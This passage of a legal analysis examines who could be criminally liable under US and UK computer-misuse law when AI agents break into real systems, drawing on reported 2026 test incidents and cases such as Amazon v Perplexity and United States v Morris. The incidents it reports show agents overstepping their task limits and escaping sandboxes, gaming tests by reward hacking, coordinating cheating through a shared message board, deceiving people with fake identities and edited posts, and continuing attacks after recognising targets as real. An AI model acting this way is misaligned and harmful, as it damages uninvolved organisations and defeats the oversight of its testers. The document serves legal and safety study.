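OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

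The agents were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. Anthropic had also left out the filters and monitoring it uses for public versions of Claude, though the models still had their ordinary safety training.

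The three models involved in the incidents reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude took that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Earlier in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

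An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because it had told Claude that nothing it found was real. That seems fair for the research model. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after its reasoning had identified a real company. In two of the runs, however, it also reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

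Irregular also ran the tests in the incidents at Meta and Google. According to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, Meta said that a mistake in Irregular's configuration gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the other company's internal systems.

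In May, Google's Gemini models got into three companies' servers during a hacking exercise that Irregular had set in an apparently misconfigured environment. The case came to light in September. The models used public information and guessed credentials, according to The National's *Google says Gemini model hacked three companies during test* (2026). Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that they reportedly retrieved no information.

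In August, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had exceeded the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners. One of these incidents happened at Irregular on 29 July, according to CyberScoop. That was two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular of three incidents of its own. A court might treat a mistake made after such a warning differently from one made in April.

### The UK government's test

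The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents the task of solving a challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

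In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from the attempt. AISI detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

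AISI admits to several mistakes. In some runs, its instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task, although other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear at the time that safety-trained models needed that instruction. It also accepts that it was slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved.

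Explicit limits might have helped in other incidents too. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were in scope. After its own incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the software and standing instructions from its public coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than 99%. That supports OpenAI's argument that its public products are safer than the models it tested. It also means the July test lacked a precaution that OpenAI was already using in its public coding product.

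### A research task that led to a government server

All these agents were taking hacking tests, so their hacking was expected, but an Australian case involved a task unrelated to security. *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?* (Patrick, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research team was using a model in June 2026 to research public spending on medical care. When the agent was blocked from obtaining some of the information, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

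Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. Bot Mutiny (2026), drawing on reporting by the Guardian and others, reported in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* that four Australian government systems were involved.

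The intrusion happened on 18 June. OpenAI found it in mid-August while reviewing old training and test activity after the Hugging Face incident, and wrote to the agency's public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. Nobody had asked the agent to attack anything, even in a simulation, though it may not have had all the protections of a public product, since the activity turned up in that review.

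### What OpenAI knew before July

OpenAI's report contains the most detailed evidence of how foreseeable the Hugging Face intrusion was. On 8 May, during training, an agent couldn't reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task and tried to break through to the internet. By 26 May other agents had reached it, and around then a team at OpenAI noticed some of the forbidden access. Agents also used strangers' exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face in May, though OpenAI has found no link to the July intrusion.

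On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving messages for one another, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter controls and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents were on the internet again.

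OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages, and concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The July intrusion depended on a previously unknown flaw, but several employees knew in some form that agents taking this test had attacked the systems around them. Whether that general knowledge is enough to establish recklessness is a separate legal question.

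Both the training and the test made this behaviour more likely. During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks by forbidden means, because the automatic grader checked the result but not the method. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one of the training runs behind the research prototype, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed old records after the incident.

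The ExploitGym test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer OpenAI let them work. The researchers who created ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and their paper, published in May 2026, reported that agents had succeeded by unintended routes. This is useful evidence of foresight because it was public two months before the intrusion, although finding an unintended route inside a test is very different from breaking into another company.

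### How the cheating spread between agents

The agents in the July test also influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its experiments, and that on the evening of 8 July one agent set up a message board that the others could reach. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it and had sent over a thousand messages.

Another agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others cheat. After the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in.

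A developer that tests one agent at a time could miss this kind of influence. But the 90% figure comes from a single incident rather than a controlled experiment, and it covers only agents that were already using the board. The great majority of the agents in the test never took part.

### How far test rates apply to everyday use

These figures don't measure how likely an agent in an office is to commit a crime. The published rates differ enormously even between hacking tests. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about one in 12), while Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 (about one in 23,500). AISI gave its agents internet access and included failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted successful intrusions in a very large and varied set of tests.

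AISI's results also depended heavily on the model. Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model, and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. These figures should be read with caution because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

Tests can exaggerate the danger, since testers remove safeguards, set extremely hard tasks and let agents work for a long time. An agent may also attack a real target because it thinks the target is fictional, and AISI could not yet be certain when its agents understood that their actions were real. Tests could also understate the danger if an agent behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. Even a very low rate can produce many incidents. If an agent broke into a system once in every million tasks, and its users gave it ten million tasks a day, it would break into ten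 systems a day.

The tests show that capable agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, that several developers have seen this happen, and that the choice of model, instructions and safeguards makes a large difference. AISI reported no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The Australian case, which became public later, is the closest thing to a counterexample.

### Three situations with different people to blame

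The people behind an agent may have very different knowledge and control, depending on how it came to do harm.

In a failed test, a developer or an outside tester asks an agent to hack within a closed environment, and the agent also hacks outside it. The Hugging Face case is the leading example. The testers are experts who have removed safeguards on purpose, and they can read the agents' logs. They also have a legitimate reason to run the test, since a developer must measure its models' hacking skills to know which safeguards the public versions need. When a firm such as Irregular provides the environment, knowledge and control may be split between two companies.

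An agent sent on a lawful errand may do something its user never asked for. Suppose the owner of a small hotel asks an agent to compare local room prices, and the agent guesses the password to a rival's booking system. The owner asked for nothing illegal, has probably never heard of sandbox tests and may not find out what the agent did. The developer knows much more about how the model tends to behave but nothing about this request. The Medicare intrusion began in much the same way, except that the user was OpenAI, which knew far more about its agents than a hotel owner would.

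An instruction to use any means falls between an ordinary errand and an order to commit a crime. A sales manager might tell an agent to find out what a competitor charges its biggest customers, "whatever it takes". He has told it that he doesn't much care about the method, though he hasn't chosen a crime, as he would have by ordering it to steal the price list. People also use such phrases just to ask for effort, so the words alone may not prove much. None of the incidents disclosed in 2026 clearly involved this kind of instruction. Capture-the-flag exercises leave the method open, but the testers meant that freedom to apply only to simulated targets. OpenAI found that agents strayed more often on harder tasks and when they worked for longer, which gives some reason to think that telling an agent never to give up would make an intrusion more likely.

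## When an AI agent enters a computer, who has accessed it?

The hotel owner whose agent guesses a rival's password has never touched the rival's computer, and nobody at OpenAI personally broke into Hugging Face's computers. A court would have to decide whether such people did what the offence forbids before considering their state of mind. The CFAA's basic offence applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and so obtains information. In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled for the first time on who accesses a computer when an AI agent is at work. The case was a civil dispute about shopping, but a prosecutor would have to rely on the same words.

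### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, that runs on the user's own computer. It has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy products on Amazon. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. After the launch, Amazon objected again, sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block the Assistant. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the companies were mainly fighting over Perplexity's refusal to send a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon detect when an AI agent was active and block it.

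Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA, which creates crimes and also lets victims sue, and under a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts until trial. She accepted that the Assistant had the shoppers' permission, but thought Amazon would probably show that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission too. The law firm WSGR reports that she found the question close. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, suspended the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

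On 4 August a panel of three appeal judges set the injunction aside. They held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers, because the shoppers had done so. The panel decided only how likely Amazon was to win on the evidence so far. Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger group of judges. According to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026), it argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that its ruling should not "occupy the field" where there was so little case law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

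### How the court decided that the shopper had access

Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, began by tracing the data's route. When a shopper gives the Assistant a task, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. He found the clearest account of this in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group had filed jointly with Mozilla and three other organisations. According to the brief, Comet consists of the browser and the Assistant, both on the shopper's machine, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon, and it never sends the shopper's password to Perplexity's servers. The court concluded that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers.

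Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the store. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had compared the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. Perplexity preferred to compare it to the Safari browser filling in a customer's address at the checkout. The judges relied on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) rather than choosing between these comparisons. In that case, the Supreme Court said that accessing a computer means entering the system or a part of it. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering.

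The Assistant could not be the one that accessed Amazon either. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and Judge Smith read that word to mean a person. The definition he cited, from the federal chapter on firearms, covers individuals and companies but not software. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

This remark rules out the Assistant as the "whoever", but it doesn't show who was using the tool. Perplexity could also be a "whoever", because it is a company. The deciding point in Perplexity's favor was that the requests came from the shopper's computer, for a task the shopper had chosen.

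The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve a genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's suit was civil, but the rule still applied because the CFAA's words have the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. Holding Perplexity liable would have extended the statute far beyond its purpose of preventing hacking. It might also have exposed shoppers to prosecution for conspiring with or helping Perplexity.

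The rule of lenity would help OpenAI less. EFF and its allies noted in their brief that a congressional committee in 1984 compared the forbidden conduct to "breaking and entering". Using stolen credentials to take over a company's servers is the kind of conduct Congress had in mind, even though Congress did not have in mind an AI agent doing it. A court might still find the statute ambiguous about who the intruder was.

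The ruling on the California claim is less persuasive. That statute applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer, and it defines access to include instructing a computer or causing input to it. The court held that the claim failed along with the federal one because it raised the same question of which person had accessed the computer or caused the access. But more than one person can cause the same access. The shopper asked for a product and Perplexity's servers determined how to get it, so there is a good argument that both the shopper and Perplexity caused the requests that reached Amazon.

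The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for agentic AI. They left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers. They also left open claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) lists unsettled questions, including what happens when an agent contacts another company's server directly and whether the distinction between tool and person will hold as agents become more autonomous.

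### Power Ventures and the borrowed password

Ten years earlier the Ninth Circuit had ruled against a company that also had its users' permission. Power Ventures ran a website that displayed a person's social media accounts on one page. With users' consent, it entered their Facebook accounts and used them to send promotional messages. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power continued. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that no court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before Judge Chesney did.

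The panel in *Amazon* did not overrule *Power Ventures*. It said the earlier judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on whether it was authorised to do so. If Perplexity ran the Assistant on its own servers and logged in from there, its position would look much more like Power's.

Wu's main complaint in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026) is this dependence on software design. Agents increasingly run on their providers' computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, uses its own virtual computer. Two shoppers could give identical instructions to two agents, and only one of the providers would have accessed the shop's computers. Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. A provider whose agent follows the user's directions would be presumed to have the same right of access as the user, unless the provider used the visit for its own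 purposes.

In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, went further and argued that a service acting at a user's request "does not act at all" under the CFAA. They worried about journalists and researchers who use automated tools to investigate large platforms. If a letter of objection were enough to make a tool illegal, a platform could use one against the people investigating it.

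Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the Ninth Circuit has relied on in interpreting the CFAA, would apply the law of agency to shared passwords. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a post published by Reason before the ruling, Kerr (2026) argued that someone who borrows a password is authorised only while acting for the account holder. He once gave his assistant the password to a Gmail account so that she could collect his students' assignments, and in law she had the same rights as he did. But a man who paid a customer's employee for a password and used it for his own profit had no rights. Kerr also wondered whether an Amazon login protects a private space in the relevant sense, since many websites use accounts mainly to keep track of customers.

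Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), commented that courts have disagreed about who acts online. In a copyright case about a remote video-recording service, the court found that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. But in 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, which Goldman understands to have supplied software that ticket brokers ran themselves. He expects courts to examine more closely how AI providers help their users, leading to different results in similar cases and high legal costs. He also suggested that Amazon might sue shoppers if, under the ruling, they are the ones who accessed Amazon.

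### When the agent chooses the target

In these disputes a person wanted the agent or service to visit the website, but in the intrusions of 2026 the agents chose the targets themselves.

| Case | Who set the task | Whose machines ran the agent or service | Who chose the computer to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet on Amazon | The shopper | The shopper's, with instructions from Perplexity's | The shopper |
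| Power Ventures | Power, with its users' consent | Power's | Power |
| A hotel owner's agent, running in the cloud | The hotel owner | The developer's | The agent |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's | The agents |

In the Hugging Face case, the reasoning in *Amazon* suggests that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face. The agents ran in OpenAI's test environment, so they did not reach the outside world through a customer's browser. OpenAI was also the user, so it could not attribute the access to a separate user.

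The hotel owner's case is harder because the intrusion came from the developer's servers, but the owner made the request. The developer knew nothing about it. The owner asked only for room prices, whereas Perplexity's customers had sent the Assistant to Amazon. Treating the owner as the intruder would create the same risk to ordinary users that worried the Ninth Circuit.

A defence lawyer could argue that nobody accessed the rival's computer. If a robotic lawnmower rolls through a hedge into a neighbour's garden, most people would say the mower went in, not its owner. The CFAA punishes only a person who accesses a computer, and an agent is not a person. On this view, the statute doesn't apply to an intrusion that no person directed.

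Agency law does not solve this problem. If Kerr's assistant had read his private letters while collecting the assignments, she would have exceeded her authority and become a trespasser. An AI agent that exceeds its task also acts outside its user's authority, but there is no human assistant to hold responsible. Wu's exception, for providers that pursue their own ends, would not obviously apply either, because a developer gains nothing from a break-in at a small hotel. The presumption wouldn't identify the intruder, although the entry would still be unlawful because the owner had no right to enter the rival's system.

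The wording of the offence weakens the argument that nobody accessed the computer. Congress wrote "intentionally accesses", which suggests that a person can also access a computer unintentionally. If access always required someone to choose the target, the word "intentionally" would add little. At least where a company runs an agent on its own servers, the better reading is that the company accesses whatever those servers enter. Companies already do most things online through automated systems, and nobody in *Power Ventures* seems to have thought it mattered which requests an employee had sent by hand. On this reading OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, but it would be guilty only if the prosecution could also prove the mental element.

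### "Causes a computer to perform any function"

The British statute, the CMA, largely avoids the question. The conduct element of its section 1 offence is causing "a computer to perform any function", and the computer need not be the victim's. OpenAI caused its own machines to perform functions when it started the test, and the hotel owner did the same by typing a request. Perplexity's servers cause the shopper's computer to perform functions whenever they send it instructions. An English prosecutor could therefore establish this part of the offence against all three without deciding who had accessed which computer.

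But this broad wording only shifts the difficulty to when the operator must know that the access is unauthorised. Section 1 also requires the defendant to know this "at the time when he causes the computer to perform the function". If the relevant function is starting the agent, only the operator's knowledge at the start counts. If the operator is still causing functions days later, knowledge gained by then also counts. The Act doesn't specify which view is right for a system that keeps choosing its own steps.

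Section 3, which covers impairing a computer, applies to a person who does an unauthorised act, and provides that doing an act includes "causing an act to be done". If an agent wipes a stranger's database, the prosecution can therefore prove the act by showing that the operator caused the wiping. One of the CFAA's damage offences similarly applies to a person who knowingly causes the transmission of a program, code or command, and doesn't mention access in its description of the conduct. Under both provisions, the conduct element depends on what counts as causing something.

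### Causation and intervening acts

Criminal courts first ask whether the result would have happened without the defendant's conduct. OpenAI's conduct clearly meets this test, because there would have been no agents to break in without its experiment. The work of the people who built its servers meets the test too, so courts also ask whether the defendant's contribution was close enough to the result to justify blame, and whether something else intervened.

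Another adult's free and informed choice usually breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier was not guilty of manslaughter, because the user had chosen to inject himself. A developer might argue that its agent also made a choice. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, considered whether to join the attack and wrote down their reasons.

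But the rule in *Kennedy* depends on regarding adults as responsible for their own decisions. If an agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held, its decisions can't relieve the person who started it of responsibility. A court would more naturally treat the agent's decisions like the behaviour of an animal or a faulty machine, and ask whether they were out of the ordinary.

*Empress Car* (1998) suggests how that might work. A company kept diesel in a tank beside a river, and an unknown person opened the tap. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. Lord Hoffmann asked whether the stranger's act was a normal fact of life or something extraordinary. In *Kennedy* the Lords confined this approach to pollution offences of that kind, so it is no longer a general rule about human intervention. It still seems a sensible way to think about intervention by a machine.

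The escape of OpenAI's test agents on 8 July was hardly extraordinary after the escapes in May and the takeover of an internal service that the company found on 5 July. OpenAI could argue that the further step of breaking into an unrelated company was different in kind. A hotel owner would have a much stronger argument that nobody expects a request for room prices to end in a break-in. What counts as extraordinary may change as such incidents become better known.

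A person who takes control of somebody else's agent can still break the chain of causation. Suppose a criminal hides instructions on a travel website that tell any visiting agent to copy a hotel's customer records. The criminal's deliberate act, rather than the request from the agent's owner, would naturally be treated as the cause of the theft. If nobody intervened in this way, a court could find that the developer and the operator both caused the harm, since the law doesn't require a single cause.

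An operator can also satisfy the conduct element by failing to act. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and had a duty to act once he knew about it. By the same reasoning, an operator that learns its agent is damaging someone else's server and leaves the agent running may be responsible for the damage that follows. In OpenAI's case, a prosecutor would look at whether anyone had known enough to stop the test before 19 July.

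### Innocent agency

A person who uses somebody blameless to commit a crime is as guilty as if he had committed it himself. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium drug, and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although the death happened in a way she hadn't planned.

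A man who orders an AI agent to steal a rival's customer list is guilty even if the agent chooses the method, just as it made no difference that the child rather than the nurse gave the dose. The innocent agents in the old cases were people, so a court might prefer to call the software a tool, but the result is the same.

US federal law has a statutory version of the doctrine. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as if he had committed the offence directly, provided the act would be an offence if done by him or another person. The statute does not expressly require the intermediary to be human. It could also answer the argument about routes that succeeded in *Amazon*. A developer that designed a shopping agent to copy other people's confidential data through its customers' browsers would have willfully caused the theft, even though its own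 servers never contacted the victims.

Section 2(b) and innocent agency both attribute an intermediary's act to a person who already has a guilty mind. In *Michael*, the mother wanted the baby to die, and the child carried out the act. The agents carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face, but no one at OpenAI is known to have wanted one. Neither rule can supply the missing intention, and because section 2(b) requires a person to act "willfully", a prosecutor can't rely on causation alone.

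*Pereira v. United States* (1954) shows how far foreseeability can help. Two swindlers in Texas cashed a victim's cheque drawn on a Californian bank, and the Texas bank posted it to California for payment. Convicting them of mail fraud required proof that they had caused the use of the mail. The Supreme Court held that they had, because a bank would ordinarily post such a cheque, even if the swindlers had given no thought to it. A court could likewise hold that a user who set out to steal had caused an agent's foreseeable password-guessing. But the posting in *Pereira* only completed a fraud that the swindlers already intended, whereas the hotel owner intended no crime.

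## What must a defendant have intended, known or risked?

Innocent agency cannot supply an intention the defendant lacked, but both the CFAA and the CMA also contain recklessness offences. Some lawyers think one of these offences already covers OpenAI's test of July 2026. Whether they are right depends on what the defendant must have been reckless about.

### The mental element for each part of the offence

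A statute can require one state of mind about entering a computer, another about the lack of permission and another about the damage. The table lists these requirements separately for each statute, using the official text of the CFAA in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* and the current text of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*.

| Offence | Access or other act | Lack of authority | Harm |
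|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2)(C) | Intentional access | "Intentionally" probably applies here too | No damage necessary; the defendant must obtain information, with no separate mental element |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command; no access necessary | The damage must be unauthorised, with no separate mental element | Intentional damage |
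| CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access | "Intentionally" probably applies here too | Reckless damage |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access | "Intentionally" probably applies here too | Damage and loss, with no mental element |
| CMA section 1 | Causing a computer to perform a function, with intent to secure access to a program or data | Knowledge that the intended access is unauthorised | None necessary |
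| CMA section 3 | An act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Intention to impair a computer, program or data, or recklessness about doing so |
| CMA section 3ZA | An act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Intention to cause serious damage to human welfare, the environment, an economy or national security, or recklessness about doing so |

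Congress graded the damage offences by how far the defendant intended the damage. A first offender who causes losses of at least $5,000 faces up to ten years in prison under (a)(5)(A), five under (a)(5)(B) and one under (a)(5)(C). The CMA's maximum sentences also rise with the harm, from two years under section 1 to ten under section 3 and 14 under section 3ZA, or life in the most serious cases.

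The fault required for the damage can therefore be as low as recklessness, and (a)(5)(C) requires none. Neither statute relaxes the fault required for the intrusion in this way. Every CFAA offence in the table requires intentional access except (a)(5)(A), which requires intentional damage instead. The CMA always requires the defendant to know that he has no authority. In its guidance *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service warns prosecutors in England and Wales that "mere recklessness is not sufficient" to meet this requirement under section 1.

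The table has "probably" because the CFAA puts "intentionally" before "accesses" and does not repeat it before "without authorization". In an earlier New York University Law Review article, Kerr noted that most statutes on unauthorised access require knowledge of both the access and the lack of authorisation. In the disputes he found, defendants admitted that they had knowingly broken in but said they had not meant to cause damage. The operator of a runaway agent would deny having knowingly broken in.

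This allocation of fault can produce strange results. Suppose a tester sees the danger of running an agent in a badly secured test and ignores it. The agent escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers, and patients die. Recklessness about the deaths is enough under section 3ZA, which carries a life sentence for harm of this kind. But the tester must also have known that he was doing or causing an unauthorised act. If he did not know that the agent would touch anybody else's computer, he is not guilty under the section, though he might be guilty of manslaughter.

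Prosecutors using (a)(5) would also have to prove damage, which the CFAA defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Copying a file appears to impair neither. The cost of responding to an intrusion counts as "loss", a separate requirement. At Hugging Face, a prosecutor could point to the private repository that the agents changed and the servers on which they ran their own commands, so proving damage would probably not be the main obstacle.

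### The case for charging a reckless test

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at the US firm Ballard Spahr, argued in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that (a)(5)(B) might already apply. They wrote that deliberately disabling a highly capable model's safeguards and giving it a hacking task and restricted internet access could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. They acknowledged that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

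Their facts are good evidence of recklessness, but (a)(5)(B) covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly damages it. It fits a hacker who breaks into a server to look around and crashes it by running a program he knows is risky. OpenAI took the risk that its agents would get out and enter other people's computers. The subsection doesn't cover that recklessness about access, because it requires the access to be intentional.

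OpenAI intended its agents to break into only the computers in the test, though a prosecutor might argue that this intent is enough. Suppose a bank hires a security consultant to attack its server, and he mistypes the address and gets into a dentist's records. He meant to enter the computer at that address, but on Kerr's reading he is not guilty, because he thought he had permission. He becomes guilty if he notices the dentist's name on the screen and keeps going. OpenAI's position was better than the consultant's at the outset, because nobody there had selected Hugging Face's address, even by mistake.

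Criminal law sometimes transfers intention from one victim to another. A man who shoots at one person and kills a bystander is still a murderer. This doctrine would not help prosecute OpenAI, because attacking its own test machines was lawful, so there was no criminal intention to transfer.

The CFAA provision that lets victims sue excludes claims for the negligent design of hardware or software, which also suggests that Congress did not want the Act to cover careless engineering. This is not decisive, because recklessness is worse than negligence and the exclusion applies only to civil claims. It would still be surprising if Congress had protected careless programmers from paying damages but left them open to prison whenever their programs entered someone else's server.

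### Robert Morris and his worm

Cohen and colleagues rely partly on a student's conviction for releasing a program that spread much faster than he expected. The facts come from the Second Circuit's judgment on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991). In the autumn of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell. He wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to show how poor network security was. It could enter a computer through flaws in two common programs, through trust between linked computers, or by guessing passwords.

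Morris did not want the worm to do damage. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether each computer already had a copy. If the computer reported that it did, the worm would normally not copy itself there. Morris worried that administrators would program their computers to report a copy falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check.

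He released it on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide its origin. Machines around the country soon crashed. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

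At the time, the CFAA punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby damages information or prevents others from using the machines, causing at least $1,000 of loss. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole sentence, so the government had to prove he meant to stop people using their computers. The government replied that the word applied only to the access, because a comma separated the access from the damage.

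The Second Circuit based its decision on how Congress had changed the statute, because it was unwilling to rely on a comma. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. The 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the access. Some remarks in the committee reports favoured Morris, including a description of the crime as "malicious damage", but the court gave more weight to the change in wording. It held that the government had to prove that Morris intended the access, but not that he intended the damage.

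Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authority, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could send mail to other machines. The judges disagreed because he had exploited a hole in the mail program rather than using it to send mail, and had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account.

The decision does weaken an AI developer's possible defence that a program acted independently after its release. Morris was convicted even though he did not choose the individual computers, gave the worm no orders after releasing it and did not want to harm anyone. Independence is therefore no defence for someone who released a program to break into computers. If a student today told an agent to get into as many university servers as possible without damaging them, and the agent wiped some, *Morris* would be a strong precedent for convicting her.

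The resemblance to OpenAI's test is much weaker. Morris built the worm to enter strangers' computers, and his precautions were meant to limit the damage once it got there, whereas OpenAI's were meant to keep its agents out of such computers. A closer comparison would be a researcher who studied a worm on a sealed laboratory network and lost control of it through a flaw in the seal. *Morris* did not concern such a person, but the court quoted a Senate committee that wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. That passage, which the court used against Morris, would help to acquit the researcher.

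A worm is also better evidence of its author's intentions than an agent is of its operator's. Morris wrote the password-guessing routine himself, so a jury could infer from the code that he meant the worm to guess passwords. When an agent guesses a password, the operator may have written only "compare room prices". To prove the operator intended the guess, a prosecutor would need evidence beyond the guess itself, such as the instructions, earlier incidents or what the operator did after seeing the logs.

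### A faulty car update and a closed gate

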